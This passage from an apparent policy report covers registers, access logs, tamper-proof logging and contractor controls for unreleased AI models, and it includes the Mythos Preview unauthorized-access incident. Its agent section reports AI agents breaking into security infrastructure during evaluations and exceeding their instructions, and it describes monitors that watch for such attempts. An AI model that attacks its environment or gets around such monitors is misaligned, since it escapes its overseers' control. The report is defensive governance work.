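*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1291* (2026), in force since 5 July 2026, sets out the current templates. It follows from the Listing Act, a 2024 law that reduces paperwork for listed companies. A company opens a new section of the list whenever it identifies a new piece of inside information, and records the time to the minute. For each person in the section, it records when access began ("Obtained") and ended ("Ceased"). People with access to all inside information at all times, which might include a chief executive, can go into a single permanent section. For an outside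 firm, the company lists one contact person, and the firm records the other names in its own list.

The templates no longer ask for home addresses, private telephone numbers or surnames at birth, according to MFSA's *Implementing Technical Standards on the Extension of the Use* (2026), a circular from Malta's financial regulator. Under the same changes, when a permanent insider's access ends, the company keeps the entry and adds the end date instead of removing the person as before. The United Kingdom has not made matching changes, according to Arthur Cox's *EU MAR reforms new insider list format applies from 5 July 2026* (2026), so a company listed in both markets has to use two formats.

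An AI company could copy much of this design by opening a section for each model version, dated from the test or decision that made the version sensitive, and listing the few administrators who can access everything in a permanent section. The EU rules also require companies to keep the list electronically, restrict who can open it and preserve earlier versions, which investigators at an AI company would also need.

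A company must keep its insider list for at least five years after drawing it up or updating it. Under the 2026 regulation, it may also keep a person's data for no more than five years after that person leaves the list. Together, the two rules leave the company little choice about when to delete the data. An AI company not covered by such a law would have to choose its own period, within the limits of privacy law.

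Inside information loses its value to a trader once everyone has it, so publication ends the need for an insider list. Publication is also the legal remedy for a leak. Under Article 17, a company that has delayed an announcement must publish as soon as possible if it can no longer keep the information confidential. Model weights, however, stay dangerous after a leak, so an AI company can't close its register just because the public has heard of the model. It also has no equivalent remedy for a leak, because publishing the weights would only give more people a copy.

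Withdrawing access when someone is removed from the list also achieves more in AI than in finance, provided that the person never copied the weights. An employee who loses an account can no longer prompt the model, whereas an adviser who leaves a takeover team still remembers the price.

### The American rules for dangerous pathogens

The United States has a stricter system for *select agents*, a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses. Under Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory may not give anyone access to a select agent until the government has approved that person by name. The Attorney General first carries out a security risk assessment, and the health secretary or a senior agriculture official then decides. Approval lasts at most three years. Someone who is denied approval or loses it has 180 days to appeal.

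The definition of access covers anyone who possesses an agent or has "the ability to gain possession" of one, so a scientist with a key to the freezer counts even if she never opens it. Applied to model weights, it would also cover people who administer access systems. An approved person must continuously escort an unapproved cleaner who enters a room where access is possible.

Laboratories must keep a register, which is a current list of everyone the government has approved, and a log of each entry into an area that contains select agents. The log records the person's name, any escort, and the date and time. Laboratories keep these records for three years, and federal inspectors can arrive without notice and copy them.

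When a laboratory ends someone's access, its Responsible Official, the person who answers to the government for compliance, must immediately notify the authorities and give the reason. The reason lets them distinguish a scientist who retired from one who tried to remove a vial. Scientists may also use their approval at another laboratory for a set period. If their access ends during that period, their own Responsible Official must immediately tell the host laboratory. The same problem arises when an outside tester works for several AI developers, because a developer that dismisses her for misconduct may have no routine way to warn the others.

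The rules also require a laboratory's security plan to explain how it changes locks and permissions after someone moves or leaves. When a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, arrives or leaves, the laboratory must check the complete inventory of agents in long-term storage under that person's control. When the head of a training team leaves, an AI company could similarly compare the copies of weights it can find with the ones it has recorded.

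Laboratories keep a training record instead of a signed acknowledgement, since people often sign documents without reading them. The record must show how the laboratory verified that the employee understood the training. Everyone who has approval must take a refresher each year.

Precautions increase with the danger. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) introduced the current grading, with a "Tier 1" for the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. Before giving someone access to a Tier 1 agent, a laboratory must assess the person's suitability itself, in addition to the government's check. It must keep assessing them afterwards and have procedures for employees to report their own problems and those of colleagues. Staff who work with smallpox without an escort need a Top Secret clearance. An AI company could reserve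 its most demanding checks for access to helpful-only versions and weights.

The government can exempt a weakened strain that is no longer a severe threat, but the full rules apply again if someone manipulates it in a way that restores or increases its virulence. On the same principle, a company would reopen its register when an engineer fine-tunes a model with strong safeguards into something close to a helpful-only model, even if the original is already on sale.

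The select agent rules depend on a fixed list of things known to be dangerous. A laboratory can restrict access to the smallpox virus before a sample arrives, but an AI company often learns what a model can do only after people have used it. Some people must therefore have access before anyone knows how strict the rules should be.

An inventory is also less useful for detecting stolen weights than stolen biological agents. It can reveal a missing vial, although a thief who took a small sample of a living agent and grew more might escape notice. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a count of the company's own copies would still match its records. The rules also equate access with possession, but a person can do harm with a model just by prompting it.

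The number of people with access is a further obstacle to approval by name. A company might well ask a government to vet the few dozen people who can read its weights. But requiring approval for more than a thousand employees who prompt an internal model every day, with versions changing every few weeks, would probably delay the work so much that the company would look for ways around the requirement.

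### Six-monthly checks and outdated entries

A *recertification* is a periodic check that each person on a register still needs the access recorded there. The EU Code calls for one "at least every six months" for access to unreleased weights, whereas insider lists are updated promptly and laboratories give notice immediately. But the Code also limits authorisation to those who need it. On a natural reading, somebody who stops needing access in February should lose it in February, and the check exists to catch cases the company has missed.

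A calculation with hypothetical figures shows how much difference this reading makes. Suppose 600 people need access to a model and are on its register. Each month 18 of them (3 per cent) stop needing it, and 18 others take over their work and join the register. If the company removes names only at a six-monthly check, the number of outdated entries grows from zero to 18 after one month and 108 after six. The register then holds 708 names, about one in seven of which should not be there. Because the number of outdated entries grows steadily between checks, its average is half the peak, or 54.

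Suppose the company links the register to its personnel records, and the link immediately removes 90 per cent of these people. That leaves only 1.8 outdated entries a month for the check to find. They build up to about 11 after six months, and the register contains about 5 of them on average.

| How the company removes outdated entries | Average number | Just before a check |
|---|---|---|
| Six-monthly checks alone | 54 | 108 |
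| Three-monthly checks alone | 27 | 54 |
| Monthly checks alone | 9 | 18 |
| Personnel records catch 50%, six-monthly checks find the rest | 27 | 54 |
| Personnel records catch 90%, six-monthly checks find the rest | 5 | 11 |

To get the average down to about 5 with checks alone, the company would have to recertify everyone roughly every 18 days. Even monthly checks would mean about 7,400 decisions a year, compared with about 1,400 for checks every six months. Managers who face that many decisions tend to approve whole lists without reading them.

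Careless checks leave more outdated entries in the register than the table suggests, because an entry that survives one check stays until the next. If reviewers recertify on schedule but wrongly approve a quarter of the outdated entries each time, the number of outdated entries settles at 36 just after a check and 144 just before it. The average is 90, far more than the simple calculation predicts.

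The 90 per cent figure is the most doubtful assumption. Personnel records show departures, transfers and contract dates, but not when a tester has finished a task and returned to ordinary work in the same team. At an AI company, where many people need a model for one experiment, such cases could easily make up half the total. The average would then be 27, no better than three-monthly checks alone. *Time-limited access*, which a computer withdraws when the period granted for a task ends, handles these cases better than either method, as long as managers set realistic end dates and don't renew access automatically.

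The calculation also counts every outdated entry equally, although a former tester who can still prompt a helpful-only model is a bigger worry than a former user of the standard version. A company can check the riskier groups more often. The invented company in the previous section had 50 people with access to its helpful-only version, so checking them monthly would take only about 600 decisions a year.

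## How use is logged and how the logs are read

Even with an accurate register, a company needs an access log, which its computers write as each request travels from an employee's laptop to the model and back. The most detailed public advice on such logs is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. It describes five levels of security, from SL1, which should stop amateur hackers, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report is about theft of weights, so parts of its advice don't fit people who only send prompts.

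### One request, from login to review

On 5 March Ana Ferreira, the invented biologist, sends a virology question to the helpful-only version of Model K. Her permission runs until 27 March, so the company's systems should allow the request and keep a record at each step.

Her request starts with an identity check, in which she enters a password and touches a hardware key. The login system records the account, device, time and result. The check can't show which person logged in if an account is shared, and RAND bans shared accounts and shared devices even at SL1. At SL2, staff must also touch the key again before any sensitive action if more than a short time (60 seconds, for example) has passed since the last check, which protects a laptop left unlocked.

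The access system then searches the register for an entry that covers this account, this version of the model, this kind of access and today's date, and records which entry it relied on. It should also record refusals, since a series of them may be an early sign that someone is trying to gain unauthorized access. The check does not work if the system uses an outdated copy of the register, or checks only that the person belongs to a broad group such as "research".

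If the entry is valid, the access system issues a credential, a string of characters that the model's server accepts as proof of permission. Ferreira's credential lasts an hour. The log should record the credential's serial number, what it permits and when it expires, but not the credential itself, because someone reading the log could reuse it. Permanent credentials are a common weakness, because a stolen one works until somebody cancels it. The contractors who misused Mythos Preview in 2026 had obtained an API key, and a key that expired within an hour might have limited what they could do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, security guidance from an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to avoid persistent credentials. At SL3, RAND would give nobody persistent access to the weights.

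The server now receives the question and the model answers it. The usual problem at this step is the service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Many employees reach a model through an internal chat page or coding tool. If the tool logs in under its own account, the server records 40,000 requests from the tool and none from Ferreira. The tool has to pass on the name of the person who made each request, and the server should reject any request without one.

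The server's record of the request might look like this:

| Field | Invented record |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 March, 10:14:07 |
| Person and account | Ana Ferreira, 4471 |
| Device | Laptop L-208 |
| Model and version | Model K, helpful-only version of 20 February |
| Permission relied on | Register entry 932, ends 27 March |
| Credential | Serial number 77120, expires 11:00 |
| Action | One prompt of 212 words; answer of 640 words; no tools |

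A log with good records can still miss much of a model's use if some machines don't write to it. Model K might run on the main server, a research cluster and an engineer's test machine. If only the main server writes to the log, use on the other two is not recorded. OpenAI's monitoring of models had a similar gap. Until the summer of 2026 it concentrated on internal deployments and the company's largest training runs, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not covered every run in which a model used tools. A company can look for missing sources by comparing the log with an independent measure of the same activity. For example, if a cluster spent 300 hours running Model K and the log contains no requests to the model there, the log is missing that cluster's records.

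Each machine should send its records to separate storage within seconds, before anyone has time to change them. Records can be lost on the way if a connection breaks, so each machine should also number them. A jump from 5,017 to 5,062 then shows that 44 are missing.

In the last step, software compares the records with fixed rules and with each user's normal behaviour, and a person reads whatever it flags. At RAND's SL3, staff also inspect a sample of sensitive activity, whether or not the software has flagged it. Reviewers often lack context. A rule that flags questions about viruses would flag everything Ferreira does, and a reviewer who can't open the register can't tell that virology is her job.

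Because any of these steps can fail without anyone noticing, somebody outside the security team should test them together, for example by sending a harmless but forbidden request and following it through to the reviewer. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give this kind of work to internal auditors, employees who report to the board. Auditing the systems around a model can show whether the log captures the interactions that matter. Gomez and colleagues expect the findings to stay valid longer than those from tests of the model itself, because logging and access controls change more slowly than models do. That is probably true of the central log, but it seems less likely for the machines that feed it, since an AI company may add new model variants and internal tools every few weeks.

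### Events or content

The event log entry for Ferreira's request shows that she accessed the model but not what she asked. A content log also keeps the prompt and the answer. The choice between them matters most when an investigator has an unforeseen question months later.

Suppose that in September the police find a laboratory protocol and suspect that it came from Model K. The event log shows that six of the 50 people with access to the helpful-only version used it in the relevant week. Only a content log could show which of them, if any, asked for the protocol, and so clear the others. For some questions the event log is enough. In the earlier example, the times alone prove that the 140 requests from the biologist's account on 9 April came after the permission had ended. Only the content would show whether she was finishing her tests late or somebody was using her account for something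 else.

Like any log, a content log identifies only an account, and it doesn't show what the person did with the answer afterwards.

Logs that keep content need protection themselves. A log of a helpful-only model may contain the instructions that the company is trying to keep from spreading. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts a sensitive model's outputs among the assets that need protection, because a rival could use them to distil the model (train another model to imitate it). The company therefore needs a separate register of who can read the content log. If 50 people can use the helpful-only version and another 200 engineers can read its logs, 250 people have access to the dangerous answers.

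Privacy is a stronger objection to storing requests and answers than disk space. Employees put personal matters into prompts, and the law limits what an employer may read and in many cases requires notice. If 2,000 people each send 100 requests a day, and each request and its answer take up 20 kilobytes, the company has to store only 4 gigabytes a day, though AI agents working around the clock can produce far more.

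A company can also scan each prompt as it arrives, keep the result and discard the text. This protects privacy but makes the alerts hard to use. If the software labelled a prompt "dangerous" and the reviewer can't see the prompt, the reviewer has to trust the label or question the employee.

A workable compromise is to keep events for years and content for a shorter period, say 90 days, in encrypted storage that opens only when two people approve. The event log can hold a fingerprint of each prompt and answer, which is a short value calculated from the text. After the company deletes the text, the fingerprint can still confirm that a document found on somebody's laptop is exactly the answer the model gave. The fingerprint can't be used to recover the text, and changing one comma in the document prevents a match. Ninety days is too short for investigating a backdoor discovered a year later,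 so a company might keep content for longer where people can alter training data or use a helpful-only version.

### Protection against tampering

The administrators of the machines that write a log are the people best able to alter it, and they may also have access to the model. A company can reduce this risk by having different administrators run the model and the log storage, so that the first group can't change stored records and the second can't access the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same separation of duties for any operation with a broad effect on a system.

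Write-once storage accepts new records but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted until a set date. RAND introduces it at SL2 for all "sensitive interactions", meaning direct access to weights and to the code and settings that protect them. Software can enforce this restriction, but an administrator with enough privileges may be able to switch the software off. At SL4, RAND therefore moves the protection into hardware, using a one-way link that carries the records to a separate network and lets no commands travel back.

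A *hash chain* makes any change that does occur visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and a small change in the text gives a quite different value. In a chain, the computer calculates the value for each record from the record itself and the value before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is record number i, h(i) is its value and H is the hash function. Each value depends on every earlier record, so changing one record alters every later value.

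In a simple example, each record is the number of files that someone copied, and the function H multiplies the previous value by 17, adds the record and takes the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from an agreed value of 10. Three records show 3, 50 and 4 files, and someone later changes the 50 to a 5.

| Record | Files copied | Calculation before taking the remainder | Original value | Value after the change |
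|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 × 10 + 3 = 173 | 76 | 76 |
| 2 | 50, changed to 5 | 17 × 76 + 50 = 1,342 | 81 | 36 |
| 3 | 4 | 17 × 81 + 4 = 1,381 | 23 | 34 |

Nobody edited the third record, but its value has changed from 23 to 34. This toy function has only 97 possible values, so someone could easily find a different text that produces the same value. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2 to the power of 256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same one.

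The chain protects the log only if the company keeps a recent value somewhere else. A person who could rewrite the whole log could change a record and replace all the values so that they are consistent, as in the altered sequence of 76, 36 and 34. But if an auditor outside the technical team received the value 23 when the computer wrote the third record, the mismatch with 34 reveals the change. The auditor should also receive the number of records, to show whether someone has cut off the end of the log. A company might send both figures every hour.

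A hash chain can't restore a lost record, so the company still needs the write-once copy. The chain also doesn't protect against records that were false from the start or events that no machine recorded.

### When an AI agent sends the request

An *AI agent* is a program that uses a model to work through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An employee can give an agent one instruction in the morning, and by evening it may have sent thousands of requests, some of them through other agents it started. Nobody appears to be responsible for these requests if the log identifies only the agent, but a log that identifies only the employee attributes actions to her that she may never have asked for.

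This second mistake is serious because agents do exceed their instructions. After OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never did. The test was designed to provoke such behaviour, so the figure doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary work. But it does mean a log entry showing an agent's attempted break-in is poor evidence that the employee who started the agent wanted one. An investigator needs the employee's instruction to find out, which is another reason to keep content.

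For each action, the record has to name the agent, the person it acts for and the permissions that the person passed on. Suppose that Ferreira starts an agent to grade 500 answers from her tests:

| Actor | Started by | Acts for | Permissions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 88, running on the standard Model K | Ana Ferreira | Ana Ferreira | Read the test folder; write grades; start other agents; until 18:00 |
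| Agent 88-1, running on the standard Model K | Agent 88 | Ana Ferreira | Read answers 1 to 250; until 14:00 |

Ferreira is allowed to prompt the helpful-only version, but she doesn't pass that permission to agent 88 because grading doesn't require it. Agent 88 in turn gives agent 88-1 only some of its own permissions. Under this rule, no agent can do more than the person behind it, and its permissions end when hers do. An agent with broad permissions of its own would be much riskier, because it could fetch material for employees who have no right to see it. If agent 88-1 tries to open another folder, the system blocks the attempt and logs that it came from an agent two steps away from Ferreira.

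Some agents run on a schedule, or take instructions from a whole team in a shared chat. For a scheduled agent, the log can include the employee responsible for it and the event that started the run. For an agent with several users, it can include whoever gave the latest instruction, but earlier messages from other people may have shaped what the agent did. In such cases the log can narrow the list of people to ask but may not identify one person.

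Thiergart (2025) counted AI models themselves as insider threats in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, as does the EU Code of Practice. The *SL5 Standard*, on which she is first author, accepts that idea but leaves measures aimed specifically at misbehaving models to a later version.

### Why a person has to check the alerts

Software that looks for suspicious use will sometimes flag innocent people, and since nearly everyone is innocent, most of its alerts will be false. In an invented example, a company has 2,000 users and the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, or two people, each day, which makes about 730 false alerts a year. If one wrongdoer misuses the model on ten days and the software catches the misuse on half of those days, it produces five true alerts, so only one alert in 147 is true.

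Making the software less sensitive improves that ratio but lets more misuse through. The second line below repeats the example. The other lines show hypothetical settings of the same software, with guesses for how often each would catch the wrongdoer.

| Daily false-alarm rate | Share of bad days caught | False alerts a year | True alerts a year | True alerts as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
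| 1% | 80% | 7,300 | 8 | 1 in 914 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 730 | 5 | 1 in 147 |
| 0.01% | 20% | 73 | 2 | 1 in 38 |

If the company suspended everyone the software flagged, it would suspend an innocent person twice a day. Checking the alerts by hand is more practical. At half an hour each, 735 alerts take about 370 hours, perhaps a fifth of one employee's working year. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has dismissed more than 100 alerts in a row will dismiss the next one without reading it.

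Grouping the alerts by person helps a good deal. If false alarms struck users at random, about 12 innocent people would collect three or more alerts in a year, while the wrongdoer would have about a 95 per cent chance of doing so. Reviewers could then look closely at 13 people instead of skimming 735 alerts. RAND similarly recommends adding up unusual behaviour across all of a user's sessions. In practice, false alarms tend to fall on the same people, such as testers whose ordinary work looks dangerous, and a method that misses a wrongdoer's behaviour once may well miss it again. A real list would therefore be longer than 13 names and less likely to include the wrongdoer.

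Few measured results are available to replace these invented rates, and AI companies do not appear to publish error rates for their staff monitoring. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding about employees convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40 per cent of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only thieves who were caught, and it doesn't show how many innocent colleagues also seemed worrying. Still, it suggests that companies should give staff a simple way to report concerns as well as using monitoring software.

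### What published controls cover

RAND drew up its levels after interviewing more than 30 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions to records and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account reached the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Uneditable records of all sensitive interactions; a search for stray copies of the weights |
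| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two approvals for changes to sensitive code; limits on the number of people with access; inspection by hand |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Logs protected by hardware; a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who physically enters |

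SL2 does not cover insiders, so a company could meet it with excellent logs and little protection against its own staff. RAND acknowledges that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a company at that stage. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were much further behind. Her estimate was a personal impression from working with the industry and is now well over a year old. If she was right, most developers at the time had yet to complete the controls aimed at insiders.

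At SL3, nobody has unrestricted read access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on them through a connection that limits how much data can leave, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. The limit on data matters as much as the limits on people. RAND suggests that a researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, at which rate it would take 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model. It also advises companies to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less. Extracting a tenth would take about eight years, which still leaves time for someone to read the log. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be safe unless a company cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

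Starting at SL3, RAND's advice also covers people who only send prompts. It recommends automated and manual checks for dangerous questions, and advises against any separate route to a highly capable model that avoids those checks. Testers of a helpful-only version have to ask dangerous questions, so a company would need to let their questions through but still log them.

Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn the highest of RAND's levels into a standard, though RAND did not intend the levels as one. Security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies helped. The March 2026 draft covers people as well as machines. Two people must authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and for operations on weights at least one of them must hold the highest of five internal clearances. Monitoring increases with clearance, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits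 to close observation of a person's activity in restricted systems. The draft has no chapter on audit logs because it covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a project to formally develop standards for such high levels, including requirements for personnel.

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to recommending both a register and a log. It advises companies to keep accurate, current records of employees' credentials, permissions and access to systems, and to use tools that log what people do and detect unusual activity. It also advises them to require two or more administrators to cooperate in security-critical tasks. The guidance draws on what member companies have published and on discussions with their security experts, so it probably resembles what some of them do,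 but it doesn't attribute any practice to a particular company.

Companies have published more about approvals than about logs. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service that sent researchers' and developers' access requests to approvers designated by policy. Storage that contained model weights required approval from more than one party, and access to it expired unless renewed. GPT-4 suggested narrow roles to people who might otherwise have asked for broad ones, and humans checked the choice. OpenAI listed the ability to audit access among its aims but withheld details of how it detected misuse. The description is more than two years old, and because it concerns the research environment, it doesn't show how OpenAI approved people who only prompted an unreleased model.

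Anthropic's plans of October 2024 also called for a second person to approve an engineer's access to the weights in advance. This is weaker than RAND's rule, which requires a new decision for every copy, because once two people have agreed to a week's access, the engineer can act alone for the rest of the week.

The stricter requirements OpenAI introduced for Astra in August 2026 mostly concern computing workloads. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, whenever Astra works as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI added eleven days later that simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive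 behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing without proof that the alarm is real makes sense for a training run, because the company loses only time if the alarm was false. OpenAI does not describe applying this rule to employees' access. Doing so would be harsh, because employees could lose their access when a colleague was slow to answer a page.

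Two items in the August requirements do affect people. OpenAI said it was reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force when nobody is using them, and improving its collection and monitoring of security logs. But it listed both under the security of its research environments and didn't mention a register of staff or a review of what individual employees do. The monitors examine the model's actions, so they might catch an employee who told Astra to steal data, but they wouldn't necessarily catch one who asked it a dangerous question that involved no tool use.

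## Contractors, vendors and outside testers

People who work for another company are the hardest to record. An AI developer's payroll department finds out when one of its own employees resigns, but a contractor resigns to the outside firm that employs them. The developer may see only an account in that firm's name. The firm knows who uses the account, who passed a background check and who has left, but it has little reason to share this unless the contract requires it.

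Some people with access to an unreleased model work for a *vendor*, a company that the developer pays to do work such as labelling data or testing a model. Others work for partners, which use the model for their own purposes, or for outside evaluators, which assess it independently. A vendor may also hire freelancers, in which case even the vendor's payroll doesn't show when someone no longer needs access.

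The register holds more outdated entries when employers are slow to report that contractors have left or changed work. Suppose that 150 contractors can prompt Model K, as at the invented company, and that six of them leave or change work each month. If their employers send notice within a day, the register has about 0.2 outdated contractor entries on average. If they send a fresh list once a month, each change goes unnoticed for half a month on average, which leaves about three outdated entries. A quarterly list would leave about nine.

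### The Mythos Preview incident

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, it gave access only to chosen organisations so they could look for flaws in their own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 further organisations.

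Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. The article cited documents and an anonymous source. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

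The group reportedly relied on a contractor's access and an informed guess about where to find the model online. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reprints part of Bloomberg's text, adds that the contractor had permission to use Anthropic's models and software for evaluation work, through a company for which the contractor had done such work. The forum's members look for information about unreleased models. They reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks and tried things like building simple websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

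The reprinted passage seems to call both the anonymous source and the contractor "the person". If they are the same person, the reassuring account of the group's motives comes from someone with a lot to lose.

Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company said it had found no breach outside its vendor environment, meaning the computer systems a vendor uses to do its work. By 28 April it had withdrawn the group's access and reported no other concerns about access control, according to CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre. If Bloomberg's source was right about the dates, the group had the model for two to three weeks.

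In April, an outsider reported a breach by data-labelling contractors to Anthropic. This is probably the same episode that Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model and the small number of people all match. But the accounts differ on how the people got in. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article in The Next Web, says the data labellers got an API key through a security flaw. The contractor in Bloomberg's account evaluated models and already had permission to use some of them. Both accounts could be true if the vendor did both data labelling and model evaluation.

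Much else remains unconfirmed. Bloomberg withheld the vendor's name for security reasons, and Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* cites an Australian newspaper that could not identify the vendor. CAL-CSIC reports that there were three unauthorised users, but took this number from press reports. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's published statements neither confirm nor specifically deny this. CAL-CSIC also says the model was released to partners on 14 April. If that is correct, the group had the model a week before the partners did, but the date may be a mistake.

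It is also unclear whether the contractor still worked for the vendor. The Next Web describes the person as currently employed there, while Bloomberg says the person had "performed contract work", which could also describe a job that had ended. The difference matters for a register because a former contractor should not have had any access.

### What a list of names could have caught

If the contractor's job had ended, a register with an end date for each person could have triggered the account's closure before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A register could also have helped if the job was still going on. The group had to guess where the model was, which suggests that nobody had assigned it to the contractor. An access system that required a register entry for the specific model version would then have refused the request, no matter how good the guess was.

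A register would also have saved time afterwards, because Anthropic could have looked up everyone at the vendor with access to its models instead of asking the vendor for names during an investigation.

A register would not have identified the other members of the forum, because anyone who used the contractor's login would have appeared in the log as the contractor. Unlike a register, a hardware key makes a login harder to lend, and a log of devices might show one account in use in two cities. The group also chose dull tasks, which would have made its use look normal.

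A list also needs a system that enforces it. Ram Varadarajan, the chief executive of a company that sells security technology, told SiliconANGLE that access controls "are a policy, not an architecture". He has a commercial interest in saying this, but the incident supports his point. The Next Web likewise attributes the incident to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls.

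*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security chief, who thought that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access, making a leak almost inevitable. He was estimating from outside, but the figure is plausible, since 50 organisations with 40 users each would make 2,000 people. By June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

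### Who should keep the list

A developer can list every outside user itself, let each vendor keep a list that the developer may audit, or allow outsiders to work only on devices that the developer owns. Little is public about which of these methods AI companies use. The Glasswing contracts are known to include a non-disclosure agreement. In a letter reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, from his office, the American congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that the agreement stopped partners from telling other organisations about the flaws they found. A developer can't use such an agreement to find out who is logging in.

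The fullest published set of contract terms concerns outside evaluators. It comes from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They suggest access that expires on a fixed date, a procedure for ending it, a search for dormant accounts and a duty to report breaches. They also suggest that the developer assess an evaluator's security before giving access. The table adapts these ideas to contractors in general and adds more specific terms for named users and departures.

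| Arrangement | Named users | Departures | Logs | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer lists everyone | The vendor supplies each name before access begins; nobody shares an account | Notice within one working day, or at once after a dismissal | The developer logs each personal account | The vendor confirms the whole list every three months |
| The vendor keeps the list | The vendor gives each person a number and keeps the matching name | The vendor closes the access that day and reports the number | Each request carries the number; the vendor shares its login records | The developer or an outside auditor may inspect the list at short notice |
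| Work on the developer's devices only | The developer issues one laptop and one hardware key to each named person | The vendor returns the laptop, and the developer cancels the key, on the last day | The developer logs activity on the laptop | The developer checks who holds each device |

The first arrangement gives the developer the most control, because its access system can check every request against its own list. It also creates paperwork. If 3 per cent of 2,000 outside users leave or change jobs each month, someone has to process about 60 removals and as many additions. Much of this work disappears if users sign in through the vendor's login system, because a departing employee can no longer log in to the model once the vendor closes their account. This doesn't cover people who stay at the vendor but move to other work, so the contract must still require the vendor to report such moves.

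A central list of names is also a target for theft, since a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose whom to bribe or deceive. In October 2026, AI agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). A developer would be wise to keep its register separate from ordinary business software, although this makes the register harder to link to personnel records.

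Leaving the list with the vendor, as European securities law does with outside firms, spreads this risk and keeps personal data with the employer, but the developer then depends on the vendor to keep the list carefully. An audit that checks only a sample can miss people who have left. If a vendor's list has 100 names and five of those people have left, an auditor who checks 20 names at random has about a 32 per cent chance of missing all five. Comparing the whole list with the vendor's payroll would find them, though freelancers would need a separate check.

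The strictest arrangement is to require outsiders to work on the developer's own devices. This reduces the chance that outputs end up on a private computer, and a missing laptop is easier to notice than an unused account. But two people can still share a laptop, and anyone can photograph a screen. The developer also has to buy, send out and maintain the equipment, which might be reasonable for 20 testers but hardly for thousands of people at partner companies.

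A developer could combine these arrangements according to the access each person has. The invented company might issue laptops to the two contractors who can read its weights, list the 15 who can prompt its helpful-only version, and let the vendors keep the names of those who can prompt only the standard version. The Mythos incident shows the risk of leaving those names to vendors, because the forum's members only needed to be able to send prompts.

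### How much access evaluators need

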